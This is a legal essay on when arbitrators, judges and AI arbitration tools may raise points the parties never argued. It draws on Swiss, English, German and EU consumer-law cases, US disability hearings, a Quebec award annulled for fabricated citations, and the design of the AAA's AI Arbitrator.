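Laurent Lévy, an arbitration lawyer, noticed an awkward consequence of the decision in Wolters Kluwer's *Jura Novit Curia*. The award would have survived if the arbitrators had left the statute out of their reasons, because their error would then have been, at worst, an ordinary mistake of fact or law. So an arbitrator who relies on a point nobody raised is safer from challenge if the award doesn't mention it.

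Two other Swiss decisions concern contract terms, so they are closer to the case of the builder's missed deadline. In 2003 the court annulled an award that rested on a clause the parties had not discussed. Tschanz, in *Awards Based on Grounds Not Submitted by the Parties*, had the impression that the parties could easily have corrected the arbitrators with evidence of what the contract meant. But in June 2009 the court rejected a Hungarian company's similar complaint about unpleaded contract terms and legal provisions, according to a case note, Wolters Kluwer's *Iura novit curia*. A builder who lost in Switzerland because of a clause nobody had argued would have an arguable challenge, but it could fail.

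The Privy Council drew a finer distinction in *RAV Bahamas v Therapy Beach Club* (2021), under a Bahamian statute that closely follows the English Arbitration Act. RAV, a landlord, had evicted its tenant, Therapy, and demolished the tenant's beach club. Therapy claimed lost profits from the club and a nearby restaurant, and its expert gave a single figure for both. The arbitrator decided that the restaurant was not part of the lease and cut the figure by a third to exclude it. She then took off 15% because the expert had worked from memory, without documents. According to WilmerHale's *RAV Bahamas and another v Therapy Beach Club Incorporated (Bahamas)* (2021), neither side had made specific submissions on any discount.

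The judges accepted the 15% deduction. RAV knew that the expert had no documents and could have argued about what followed, so the issue was "in play", as English judges put it. The one-third deduction was not in play, because Therapy had offered only the combined figure, RAV had argued for nominal damages, and nobody had discussed how to separate the two businesses. The parties first learned of that deduction from the award. Although it reduced what RAV owed, RAV complained about it, and the Privy Council upheld the complaint because RAV might have won a much larger reduction if it had been able to argue for one.

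In *Gol*, the surprise concerned only the law, and the award was upheld. A buyer of an airline said that investment funds had cheated it by falsifying a balance sheet. The arbitrators, applying Brazilian procedure, accepted the buyer's account of the facts but rejected its legal theory. They held the funds liable for 92.9 million reais under an article of the Brazilian Civil Code that the buyer had not argued. When the buyer tried to enforce the award in the Cayman Islands, the funds objected that nobody had warned them about the article.

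The Privy Council found the question difficult. It thought the arbitrators would have been prudent to invite comments, but it enforced the award because the funds had been able to contest every fact, including the alleged fraud, and their Brazilian lawyers would have known how much freedom Brazilian procedure gives arbitrators. The court was also applying the New York Convention, which in its view protects only the basic requirements of a fair hearing. An English court hearing a challenge to an English award might well be stricter.

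### From noticing a point to using it

A careful arbitrator can satisfy all these legal systems with one procedure. The arbitrator notices a point that neither side argued, checks whether it is material, puts it to both sides, hears their answers, and then decides whether to use it.

An arbitrator does not have to mention a point just because they noticed it. In *RAV*, the Privy Council quoted a 1985 judgment by Mr Justice Bingham, who wrote that an arbitrator "impressed by a point" that neither side has raised must put it to them. Bingham was discussing matters likely to form part of the decision, although read literally his words would cover every good point in the file. Robert Goff, another English judge, stated the duty more narrowly in *Interbulk Limited v Aiden Shipping Co Limited (The "Vimeira")* (1984), saying that it is unfair to decide *against* a party on an issue that nobody has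 drawn to its attention. On that reading, an arbitrator who does not use the point need not mention it.

Because the duty covers only material points, an arbitrator need not write to the parties about trivial ones. In *RAV*, the landlord had to show only that the result might well have been different, not that it probably would have been. The Privy Council required even less under the New York Convention. A party who proves a serious breach need not show that it affected the decision, although a court may still enforce the award if the result clearly could not have changed. An arbitrator who is unsure whether a point matters should therefore assume that it does.

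The arbitrator should send the message to both sides at the same time and identify the clause or rule and the facts on which it seems to depend. The message should ask a neutral question, such as "Does either party rely on clause 14, and if so, with what effect?", which leaves the parties to decide whether to use the point. If the arbitrator writes "The claim appears to be barred by clause 14" instead, the owner learns what to argue and the builder learns that the arbitrator has half decided.

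The parties then need enough time and freedom to answer. A short written reply may be enough for a pure question of law, but not for a point that depends on its own facts. In the Singapore case *CAJ v CAI*, the contractors raised such a point in their closing submissions, and the court held that this was too late for the other side to bring evidence. If the builder's answer is that the owner waived the deadline by telephone, the arbitrator has to hear witnesses about the call.

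Sometimes neither side takes up the invitation. Lisa Spagnolo, commenting on Lévy's article, wrote that this had happened in Australian courts, and she doubted that an arbitrator could then use the point, because arbitration depends on consent. Her doubt seems justified when the point concerns a right that a party can waive, like the builder's deadline, because a party who has read the arbitrator's letter and still does not invoke the clause has made a choice. If the arbitrator does use the point, the award should record who raised it and how each side replied, so that a court can check.

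### The objection that a hint takes sides

When an arbitrator notifies both parties of a point nobody argued, usually only one of them benefits. German law has dealt with this problem most directly in cases about limitation, the rule that a creditor must sue within a certain time. Under section 214 of the German Civil Code, the debtor may refuse to pay once that time has passed, although the debt still exists. A court considers this right only if the debtor invokes it. Article 2247 of the French Civil Code also bars judges from raising limitation themselves.

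A German judge who spots that a debt is too old faces a conflict between section 139, which encourages hints, and the duty to stay impartial. Lower courts disagreed about which should take priority. In 2003 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a judge who suggests the limitation defence to the debtor gives the creditor good reason to fear bias, so the creditor can have the judge removed from the case. Section 139 helps parties present the case they are trying to make, and the court did not think it extended to giving one of them a new defence.

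The objection is persuasive for defences of this kind. Some debtors prefer to pay an old debt, perhaps because they know they owe the money or because they want to keep a supplier. A judge who points out the defence puts pressure on that choice. The creditor also loses a case it was winning, because a supposedly neutral judge intervened.

One reply is that the hint also warns the creditor, who can then respond to the point. This is a good argument against relying on the point without telling the parties, but it does not answer the objection, because the creditor would have been better off still if the judge had neither mentioned the point nor relied on it.

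A second reply is that silence also benefits one side. If the arbitrator doesn't mention the missed deadline, the builder keeps $60,000 that it would have lost against a better-prepared opponent. That is true, but the owner had the contract and could have read it. Where both sides have lawyers, it is reasonable to let them bear the consequences of poor preparation.

The middle ground is for the arbitrator to ask about points a party has started to make. Suppose the owner had written "this claim comes far too late" without citing the contract. An arbitrator who asked what the owner meant would be clarifying an existing argument, which is the purpose of section 139. In the builder's file, the owner wrote nothing like this.

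The parties can also agree in advance that the arbitrator will disclose every material point in the file, whichever side it helps. Since neither party knows then what the arbitrator will find, neither can later say that the arbitrator favoured one side. This is the best answer to the charge of bias, but full disclosure would still help a company that wrote the contract more often than the customer who signed it, because deadlines and exclusions in standard contracts tend to favour the drafter.

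### When an AI tool finds the point

Professional bodies have begun to issue guidelines for arbitrators who use AI. They are binding only if the parties or the arbitrator adopt them. The most relevant is Guideline 7 of the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, published in 2024, which Aceris Law's *When Arbitrators Use AI* (2025) quotes in full. Under this guideline, an arbitrator must not rely on "AI-generated information outside the record" without first disclosing it to the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. If the tool cannot give sources that someone can check, the arbitrator must not assume that such sources exist.

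The words "outside the record" leave a gap in Guideline 7. The guideline would clearly apply if an AI tool found a licensing statute that nobody had cited, but the builder's contract and the deadline are already in the record. One could argue that the tool's *conclusion* about the deadline is new information outside the record, but the arbitrator could answer that the tool merely pointed to a page the parties had filed. The general duty to give a fair hearing covers both situations, since *RAV* does not distinguish between points from inside and outside the file. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) reaches the same practical result, advising arbitrators to put to the parties any new proposition that becomes material.

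The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) focused on an earlier stage in its 2025 guideline. It says arbitrators may use AI to improve the quality of their decisions, but should avoid giving it tasks such as legal analysis or research if this could influence the outcome. Arbitrators should consult the parties before using a tool, and should not use it if the parties object. They should also verify what the tool produces and take responsibility for the whole award.

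These instructions are hard to combine. A search for missed defences is legal analysis, and it is useful only if it can influence the outcome, so a strict reading of the instructions would prohibit it. The National Academy of Arbitrators, which covers labour disputes in North America, took a more workable approach in March 2026. According to Aceris Law's summary of its opinion, arbitrators must disclose when they use generative AI for research, summaries of evidence or drafting, and must get both parties' consent before AI helps with any part of the decision.

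All three assume a human arbitrator who consults a tool. In the American Arbitration Association's procedure, both parties have already agreed that an AI will analyse the case and draft the award. They therefore can't complain that the arbitrator delegated the work, but they are still entitled to a fair hearing, and their consent to an AI decision-maker doesn't extend to losing on an argument they never saw.

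American courts have not yet ruled on any of this. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to throw out an award in favour of Valve, the company behind the Steam game store, alleging among other things that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. According to Aceris Law's account of the petition, the arbitrator had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write a short article, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. He issued a 29-page award about two weeks after the last brief. LaPaglia also said that the award contained untrue statements found nowhere in the record, and that a law clerk had asked ChatGPT about a paragraph and got the answer that it looked machine-written.

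Most of this evidence is weak, and ChatGPT's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is close to worthless. The allegation about facts from outside the record is more serious, and would be serious even if the arbitrator had written every word without AI. The court never ruled on that allegation. In December 2025 it dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction because, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than $75,000. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, noted that LaPaglia's own side had cited an 1853 case for a quotation it does not contain.

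The first publicly reported annulment for AI-generated reasoning came four months later, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care home wanted about $1.2 million in back payments from a public health authority, which refused in autumn 2021. The contract allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement, but the care home's association did not send one until August 2024. The authority relied on the deadline, both sides argued about it at a half-day hearing, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim.

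So the deadline itself was no surprise, but the arbitrator's legal support for it was new. He cited one article and four decisions, and the judge found that none of them existed. Most of the case references led to unrelated decisions. The closest real match for another concerned a 30-day limit in a statute, while the decision he cited was supposed to concern a limit in a contract. His own reasoning relied on no other authorities, and the judge inferred that he had delegated his decision to an AI tool without checking the result.

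Invented references directly prove only that the arbitrator did not check them. He might have reached his own conclusion and used AI only to add support for it. The Quebec Superior Court answered that writing reasons is part of deciding, since a judge often discovers that a first impression is wrong only by trying to justify it. An arbitrator who had looked for real authorities might have changed his mind. He might equally have found some that supported him, because the Quebec Court of Appeal had already upheld a contractual 120-day notice requirement. The judge still set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, but he left open that an award might stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a lesser issue.

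The care home's side also argued that it had been denied a hearing, but it withdrew that argument, so the judgment does not establish a duty to show the parties new authorities. Still, a short email listing the five references would have given either side's lawyers the chance to find the problem before the award was issued. Many arbitrators would see no need to send one when the new cases concern a point that both sides had argued.

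### The missed deadline in the builder's file

Suppose an arbitrator, or an AI tool working for one, sees that the builder gave notice of its claim after the deadline. The right result depends on whether the owner waived the deadline by phone, which isn't recorded in the file. The table assumes that the builder can prove the call if it took place.

| Response | The owner waived the deadline | The owner did not waive it |
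| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent use | Builder pays $15,000 | Builder pays $15,000 |
| Silence | Owner pays $45,000 | Owner pays $45,000 |
| Notice and comment, owner invokes the deadline | Owner pays $45,000 | Builder pays $15,000 |
| Notice and comment, owner does not invoke it | Owner pays $45,000 | Owner pays $45,000 |

If the arbitrator silently relies on the deadline, the builder loses $60,000 without a chance to mention the phone call, and probably never learns why. If the award mentioned the deadline, the builder could at least challenge the award under the English Act by showing that evidence of the call might well have changed the result.

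If the arbitrator stays silent about the deadline, the award is very hard to attack. The owner cannot complain that the arbitrator failed to deal with the deadline because, under the test in *RAV*, someone must first have drawn the arbitrator's attention to it as an issue to decide. This silence harms an owner who would have invoked the clause if they had noticed it.

The result can depend on whether the owner waived the deadline only if the arbitrator notifies the parties of the point and lets them comment. In Singapore, an owner who relied on the clause at this stage would probably need to apply to amend the defence, and the builder would need time to bring evidence.

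Whether the arbitrator should send the letter depends on the kind of deadline. If it works like a limitation period, the owner can choose whether to raise it as a defence, and the German objection fully applies. But some deadlines are part of the claim itself. In its decision on the 120-day requirement, the Quebec Court of Appeal held that a contractor's right to sue does not arise until it has given proper notice, although an owner's conduct can, in exceptional cases, waive the requirement. German courts likewise apply certain cut-off periods even if no party raises them, because the right itself ends when the period expires.

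If the builder's contract works in this second way, an arbitrator who checks whether the builder has proved its claim will find the deadline even if the owner never mentions it. The arbitrator is then testing the builder's case rather than inventing one for the owner, and should write to both sides about the deadline before deciding. If the clause only gives the owner a defence, the arbitrator should not raise it unless the parties agreed beforehand to full disclosure.

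## When the decision-maker must look beyond what was raised

An arbitrator who does not raise the builder's missed deadline assumes that the owner chose not to raise it, or should at least bear the consequences of not doing so. That assumption is weak if a party had no realistic way of knowing about the point, and irrelevant if the rule exists to protect people outside the dispute. The law therefore gives decision-makers in some settings a power or a duty to raise points themselves.

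### Disability hearings in the United States

When officials turn down a claim for Social Security disability benefits, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency that runs the program. The agency normally sends nobody to oppose the claim. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four U.S. Supreme Court justices called these hearings inquisitorial because the judge has to investigate the facts and develop the arguments both for and against granting benefits.

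The claimant in *Sims* lost at her hearing, and the agency's Appeals Council declined to review the decision. She then sued, alleging three errors by the judge. A federal appeals court refused to consider two of them because she had left them out of her request to the Appeals Council. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Courts often hold that a party loses any point it did not raise earlier, but the reasons for this rule are much weaker when the parties are not responsible for developing the issues. Justice O'Connor, who cast the fifth vote, relied more narrowly on the agency's regulations and procedures, which had suggested to claimants that they did not need to list specific issues.

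In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), six claimants argued for the first time in court that the agency had appointed their judges unconstitutionally. All nine justices let them do so, again for different reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the majority relied on the facts that the hearings had inquisitorial features, that the judges had no special expertise in constitutional questions, and that they could not have reappointed themselves. In a footnote, the majority warned that "the scales might tip differently" for routine objections to a benefits decision. Justice Breyer, who had dissented in *Sims*, thought it generally irrelevant that a hearing was non-adversarial, according to Ballotpedia's *Unanimous U.S. Supreme Court* (2021).

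Dubin argues in *Why Carr v. Saul Should Signal the End of Common Law Issue Exhaustion in Inquisitorial Proceedings* that courts should stop creating such forfeiture rules for any inquisitorial hearing. This fits the majority's test. NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives, quotes the majority as saying that the critical feature is whether claimants "bear the responsibility to develop issues". If the judge has that responsibility, it is odd to penalise the claimant for something the judge missed.

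*Sims* and *Carr* establish what a claimant loses by not raising an issue, but not how hard a judge must look for it. Lower courts have addressed that second question. *Kane v. Heckler*, a 1984 appeals court decision, requires the judge to develop the facts "fully and fairly" and not just "sit and listen". In *Echevarria v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, Judge Mansfield described a special obligation to uncover all the relevant facts for claimants without a representative, such as Echevarria, who had left school after the eighth grade.

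The duty has limits, though. Mann (2021), in *Justices reject issue-exhaustion requirement for Social Security claimants*, describes the judge as responsible for helping claimants identify the relief they are entitled to, a broader duty than some lower courts have recognized. *Battles v. Shalala* acknowledges a general rule that judges need not investigate a claim nobody presented, and Mass Legal Services' case digest *Thompson V. Califano* records that they need not go to "inordinate lengths". Someone who claims benefits for a back injury can expect the judge to ask for missing back records, but generally not to look for a heart condition they never mentioned.

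In the German limitation cases, a judge who hinted at a defence made the creditor lose a case it would otherwise have won. A benefits judge who helps a claimant does not harm an opposing party at the hearing in this way. The public pays for the benefits, but the judge must also develop the arguments against granting them. These reasons do not justify an AI arbitrator helping one side in a dispute between two companies.

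### Consumer contracts in Europe

European Union law generally favours judicial restraint. In the European Court of Justice's *Jeroen van Schijndel and Johannes Nicolaas Cornelis van Veen v Stichting Pensioenfonds* (1995), two Dutch physiotherapists objected to compulsory membership of a pension fund, but raised competition law only at the final stage of appeal. The court held that national judges must apply binding European law even when no party has raised it, if their domestic rules let them. But European law does not require them to go beyond the dispute the parties defined, or to rely on facts other than those behind the claim. The court reasoned that this restraint reflects how most member states see the relationship between the state and the individual, protects the other side's right to defend itself, and avoids the delay that new arguments cause. It allowed for exceptional cases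 where the public interest requires a judge to step in.

Consumer contracts became the main exception. In *Océano Grupo Editorial SA v Rocío Murciano Quintero* (2000), two publishers had sold encyclopaedias by instalments to five people in Spain and sued them for missed payments. The contracts sent all disputes to the courts in Barcelona, where the publishers had their main offices and none of the buyers lived. The Barcelona judge doubted that the clause was valid but had not yet told the buyers about the claims, so they had had no chance to object.

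The European Court of Justice ruled that the judge could raise the unfairness of the clause while deciding whether the claims should go ahead. Consumers accept terms written in advance by the seller and have little power to change them. Many don't know the law, and a lawyer may cost more than the amount in dispute. The court concluded that only someone other than the two parties could correct this imbalance. It added that judges who check for unfair terms may deter sellers from using them, which helps consumers who never go to court.

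In *Elisa María Mostaza Claro v Centro Móvil Milenium SL* (2006), a mobile phone company started arbitration against Ms Mostaza Claro, who had left her contract before the minimum period ended. The arbitration body told her she had ten days to refuse arbitration and could go to court instead. She argued her case before the arbitrator, lost, and only then objected that the arbitration clause was unfair. The European Court of Justice held that a national court must annul such an award if the arbitration agreement contains an unfair term, even if the consumer did not object to it during the arbitration.

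The company and the German government objected that this would seriously undermine arbitration awards. Their objection has some merit here because Ms Mostaza Claro, unlike the encyclopaedia buyers, received a letter offering her a choice between arbitration and court. But a consumer would not learn from such a letter that the arbitration clause may be void. The ruling binds the court that reviews the award and leaves open what the arbitrator should have done.

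*Pannon GSM Zrt. v Erzsébet Sustikné Győrfi* (2009) turned the power into a duty. Mrs Sustikné Győrfi, who lived on invalidity benefit, had signed a phone company's standard contract. The company sued her in its local court, which was 275 kilometres from her home, with no direct train or bus. The European Court of Justice held that a national court must examine whether a term is unfair when it has the law and facts it needs to do so. It must disregard an unfair term unless the consumer, once informed, wants to keep it.

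This right to decline answers much of the complaint that judges are imposing protection on people. The German Federal Court of Justice treated a similar practice as grounds for suspecting bias, where a judge tells a debtor about the limitation defence and lets the debtor choose whether to use it. But any debtor can invoke limitation, including a bank that drafted the contract, whereas only consumers can invoke the unfair-terms rules, and only against terms that the other side wrote.

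### How far the duty extends

Györgyné Lintner had a foreign-currency mortgage and asked a Hungarian court to strike out terms that let the bank change the contract unilaterally. An appeal court told the trial judges to examine other terms too, including those on fees and termination, although she had not challenged them. In *Györgyné Lintner v UniCredit Bank Hungary Zrt* (2020), the European Court of Justice ruled that the trial judges had to examine unchallenged terms, but only those connected to the subject matter of the dispute. The court defined that subject matter by what the parties ask for and the legal grounds they give.

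The court set this limit partly because a judge who had to test every clause might rule *ultra petita*. The extra terms in Lintner's contract appeared to fall outside the dispute, because her complaint about unilateral changes could be decided without them. If the bank had sued her for one of the fees, the clause creating that fee would have been connected to the claim, and the judge would have had to check it.

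Within the dispute, however, *Lintner* requires more of judges than the earlier cases did. They must read a consumer's claims for substance rather than form. If the file raises serious doubts about a connected term but does not settle them, they must ask the parties for the missing documents or explanations. They must also let both sides comment before disregarding the term. These duties apply even if the consumer has a lawyer, as Lintner did and as Hungarian law required.

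The European duty applies whether or not the consumer has a lawyer. This makes it predictable, since nobody has to judge how competent a particular lawyer is, but it sometimes protects a consumer who needs no protection. American benefits judges, by contrast, owe more to a claimant who has no representative. The European approach is easier to implement in an AI system, because the system only has to recognise a consumer contract.

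*Lintner* sets a minimum, and member states may require their judges to look further. Section 71 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 still gives British judges a similar duty after Brexit. *The Active Role of Courts in Consumer Litigation*, a book on these cases, treats consumer law as distinctive enough to justify some departure from party autonomy. On that view, *Van Schijndel* still governs an ordinary commercial dispute, and an arbitrator could not cite *Pannon* as authority for searching a contract between two companies for unfair terms.

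### Rules that arbitrating parties cannot waive

Under the New York Convention, most grounds for refusing to enforce an award, including that the arbitrator exceeded their remit, count only if the losing party raises and proves them. But article V(2) lets a court refuse on its own initiative for two reasons. The first is that the law of its country does not allow arbitrators to decide that type of dispute, which lawyers call a question of arbitrability. For example, two people cannot have an arbitrator convict one of them of theft, even if both agree. The second is that enforcement would violate public policy, meaning the country's most basic legal principles.

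The public policy question arose over competition law in *Eco Swiss China Time Ltd v Benetton International NV* (1999). Benetton had licensed Eco Swiss and Bulova to make watches under its name, and ended the deal three years early. Dutch arbitrators ordered it to pay $23.75 million to Eco Swiss and $2.8 million to Bulova. Benetton then asked a court to annul the awards, arguing that the licence broke European competition law because it divided the market by keeping Eco Swiss out of Italy and Bulova out of the other member states. Neither the parties nor the arbitrators had mentioned this during the arbitration.

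The European Court of Justice held that the competition rule was important enough to count as public policy. A national court that would annul an award for breaching its own public policy must therefore also annul one that breaches this rule. The rule protects competitors and customers, who had no part in the arbitration and could not have raised the point. That protection matters even though Benetton was hardly a weak party and was using the illegality of its own contract to escape paying.

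The *Eco Swiss* judgment left arbitrators in a difficult position. According to the Dutch Supreme Court, they would have exceeded their remit if they had investigated competition law without being asked, and a court could have annulled the award for that. After *Eco Swiss*, a court could also annul an award for giving effect to an agreement that breached competition law. The European Court of Justice declined to say what arbitrators should do. The safest course for arbitrators is to ask both parties to address the point, since their answers may bring it within the remit. If both refuse, the arbitrators at least have a record of having asked, and they have good reason to hesitate before ordering payment under an agreement that looks void.

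Even public policy has to give way to finality at some stage. Benetton missed the three-month deadline for challenging an earlier award that held it liable, and the European Court of Justice allowed the Dutch courts to apply that deadline. The French and Belgian courts later kept their review of competition-law awards limited (Mourre, 2010, *Courts in France and Belgium confirm limited review of awards under European competition law*).

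Courts may review an award in more depth if one side imposed the arbitration on the other. A club that wants to play professional football, for example, has to accept FIFA's arbitration system. In *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association (FIFA)* (2025), a Belgian club had sold part of the economic rights in some of its players to an investor. FIFA fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several periods, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the sanctions. *Football* (2025), a European Court of Justice press release, explains that national courts must be able to review such awards in depth for consistency with European public policy, either at a party's request or on their own initiative.

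Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and "Effective Judicial Review" in (Sports) Arbitration* criticises the ruling for inviting courts to interfere outside the usual proceedings for annulling or enforcing an award. Such interference harms anyone who relies on an award being final. The court's reasoning is much less persuasive for two companies that negotiated their own arbitration clause, but a customer who must accept the seller's choice of AI arbitrator to buy a service is in a position closer to the club's.

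### A tribunal for people without lawyers

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is a public online tribunal whose cases include small claims and condominium disputes. The legislature designed it for people who represent themselves. Under section 42 of the Civil Resolution Tribunal Act, the member deciding a case may accept relevant information that a court would exclude, question the parties and witnesses, and gather information in any other way the member considers appropriate.

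This is a power, not a duty, and it concerns information. The section does not address whether a member should raise a good defence that a party has missed. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives some idea of how a member may use that freedom. A passenger without a lawyer complained that the airline's chatbot had misled him about refunds for bereavement travel, and the member treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but did not file them. The member could have looked for the tariff but held that the airline, as a sophisticated litigant, had to prove its own defence.

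Treating the two sides differently was reasonable, because the airline had the tariff and knew how to file it. But the result depended on the member's view of each party's ability. A member who thought less of the airline's lawyers might have asked for the tariff. An AI system with the same open-ended power would need instructions on when to use it.

### Why silence stops being decisive

These settings share a few features, though none of them has them all.

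| Setting | Inequality between the parties | Interests outside the dispute | Can the protected party decline? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US disability hearings | Claimant faces a large agency, sometimes without a representative | Public money | Claimant can drop the claim, but cannot stop the judge from considering points against it |
| EU consumer contracts | Trader wrote the terms, and a lawyer may cost more than the claim | Other consumers, through deterrence | Yes, once informed |
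| Competition law in arbitration | None required | Competitors and customers | No, though an award may become final if nobody challenges it in time |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Most parties have no lawyer, but some opponents are large companies | Usually none | Section 42 does not say |

The last column is the most useful to a decision-maker. If a rule protects a party because it is weak or badly informed, telling the party about the rule removes much of the problem, and the party can then decide what to do. If the rule protects outsiders, neither party's answer can settle the matter. *Pannon* and *Eco Swiss* therefore lead to different instructions, although both reject the idea that a judge can simply rely on a party's silence.

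Inequality alone is a less reliable guide to when a judge should look beyond what the parties raised. Almost every dispute has a stronger side, so a judge who always helped the weaker one would largely abandon party presentation. The European cases avoid this by limiting the duty to one kind of contract and one kind of defect.

### Whether own-motion review helps in practice

Decision-makers don't always carry out their duty to look beyond what was raised. In *Kane*, a 39-year-old woman without a lawyer lost her benefits after a five-minute hearing. Judge Rubin found that the administrative law judge had not properly asked about her pain, although it had an objective medical basis. His opinion put the caseload at 150,000 hearings for some 625 judges, or about 240 each. Decisions like *Kane* and *Echevarria* show how judges can fail in this duty but not how often they do, since the cases come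 from the small group of claimants who appealed.

*Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, analysed hearing decisions on adult claims from 2007 to 2015. It found that claimants with a representative won benefits at nearly three times the rate of those without one, after adjusting for factors such as age and type of impairment. Representatives usually get paid only if the claim succeeds, so they choose stronger cases, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, a gap this large suggests that the judge's own inquiries don't fully replace a representative. The report also estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard the case.

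There is little good data on the outcomes of the European duty. *The 'Ex Officio' Doctrine of the CJEU Revisited* (Józon, 2023) discusses whether the investigative powers in *Lintner* make enforcement more effective in practice. The facts of the cases give some reason for doubt. In *Pannon*, the Hungarian court first granted the phone company's request for payment, and questioned the distant-court clause only after Mrs Sustikné Győrfi objected to the order. A consumer who had ignored the order might never have benefited from the duty. Lintner sued in July 2012, and in March 2020 the courts were still arguing about how much of her contract to examine, having spent much of that time on terms she had never complained about.

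An AI tool that reads the whole contract would leave a European judge little excuse for missing an unfair clause on page 40. It would have helped the claimant in *Kane* less, because nobody had asked her enough questions. To help her more, it would have needed to be designed to notice gaps in the evidence and ask about them.

### The builder's lapsed licence

The lapsed licence in the builder's file meets the *Lintner* test of connection, because the builder claims payment and the licensing law determines whether the builder can have it. The arbitrator should raise the lapse with both sides and ask the builder for any renewal certificate.

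Suppose the licence really had lapsed. The result then depends on whom the law protects and, in some cases, on what the owner wants.

| Purpose of the licensing law | Owner relies on it | Owner declines to rely on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect the owner | Builder pays $15,000 | Owner pays $45,000 |
| Protect the public | Builder pays $15,000 | Builder pays $15,000 |

If the legislature wanted only to protect owners from bad builders, the owner can decline the protection, like the consumer in *Pannon*, perhaps because the work was mostly good and the price fair. If the aim was to keep unsafe builders out of the trade, later occupants and neighbours also have an interest, so the arbitrator should not order payment, though the owner may still choose to pay. A contractual deadline serves no comparable public purpose, so an arbitrator who raises the licence can consistently choose not to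 raise a missed deadline if it is only a defence.

Raising the licence is harsh on the builder, because the owner keeps $60,000 worth of work without paying for it. The argument from inequality may not justify this, since the owner could be a property developer with its own legal department and the builder one person with a van. In that case, only the statute's public purpose supports raising the point, and if the statute does not make that purpose clear, the arbitrator should ask the parties to address it as well.

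California has a similar licensing law, and its courts have treated it as a matter of public policy. In *Loving & Evans v. Blick* (1949), the California Supreme Court overturned a judgment confirming an arbitration award to contractors who were not properly licensed. Under a law like that, if an arbitrator ignored the lapsed licence and awarded the builder $45,000 net, local courts might refuse to enforce the award.

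## How AI arbitrators and triage tools fix the list of issues

An arbitrator has to notice the builder's lapsed licence before asking about it. A human arbitrator notices or misses it while reading the file. AI systems usually work in steps, with software first turning the papers into a list of claims, defences and questions that the later steps rely on. A point the software omits may never be decided, and a point it adds may lead to an award on a question that neither side asked.

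The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is a working example. The Association planned it for construction cases decided on documents alone and trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from earlier construction cases, according to its press release *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) now govern the procedure. They took effect on 18 February and cover any two-party dispute on the Association's online platform.

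The platform offers less than the rules allow. As of July 2026 it took only claims for money and offered no binding arbitration in California, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes*. The filing rule mentions an "other type of resolution", but an owner who wanted the roof repaired would have to claim a sum of money instead or go elsewhere.

Few parties have used the system. It had one case on its docket in February 2026, according to *The surprising case for AI judges*, The Verge's interview with the American Arbitration Association's president, Bridget McCormack. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had issued no award by March, partly because both sides must consent. The Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, cites "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%. Quinn Emanuel gives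 similar figures while reporting no awards, so the numbers probably began as estimates or test results. For now, the rules and the Association's descriptions of its software are better evidence of how the system treats issues than its record of cases.

### From filing to award

To start a case, the builder submits a brief overview of the issues, the amount claimed and a copy of the arbitration agreement, and pays $2,500. The owner has ten business days to agree to the procedure and respond briefly. The owner can file a counterclaim then or later with the main submission, for another $2,500.

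The builder then files a submission, the owner answers, and the builder replies, with ten business days for each step. If there is a counterclaim, the owner gets one more reply, limited to that counterclaim. A submission can contain a written statement, evidence, exhibits and legal authorities. The AI works on this material in four stages.

| Stage | What the AI produces | Who can respond to it |
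| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the submissions | Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties, who confirm or edit them |
| Describing the case | A case summary, the parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the human arbitrator |
| Analysing the issues | A summary of each key issue, then an analysis of it | Only the human arbitrator |
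| Drafting | A proposed award with brief reasons | Only the human arbitrator, who can rewrite any of it |

The parties have the most control at the start. They can edit the summaries of what they filed but can only comment on the description of the whole case, and they never see the analysis. The arbitrator can change the list of key issues after the parties have reviewed it, so the award may answer a different list from the one they commented on. Rule R-6(g) guarantees the parties a chance to comment on summaries of their claims, evidence, exhibits and legal authority, but it doesn't mention key issues, so their review of those depends on how the Association runs its software.

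According to the product page, the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". But under rule R-2(c), parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The American Arbitration Association's interview with its chief information and innovation officer, *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, openly describes the system as performing substantive legal analysis and proposing outcomes, and calls this influence on the arbitrator intentional.

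The human arbitrator can reject the AI's entire draft award, but a badly reasoned paragraph is easier to notice than a missing one. If the AI left out a building owner's complaint about the roof, for example, the arbitrator would have to compare the draft with the owner's submission to discover the omission.

### Errors in the list

Extraction can go wrong even when the software interprets every sentence correctly, because the same complaint can serve more than one legal purpose. Suppose the owner writes that the defects cost $15,000 to fix. The owner may mean this as a counterclaim or only as a defence, a reason to pay the builder less. If the builder proves its $60,000 claim, the owner pays $45,000 either way. If the builder's claim fails, the owner recovers the $15,000 only if the complaint is treated as a counterclaim.

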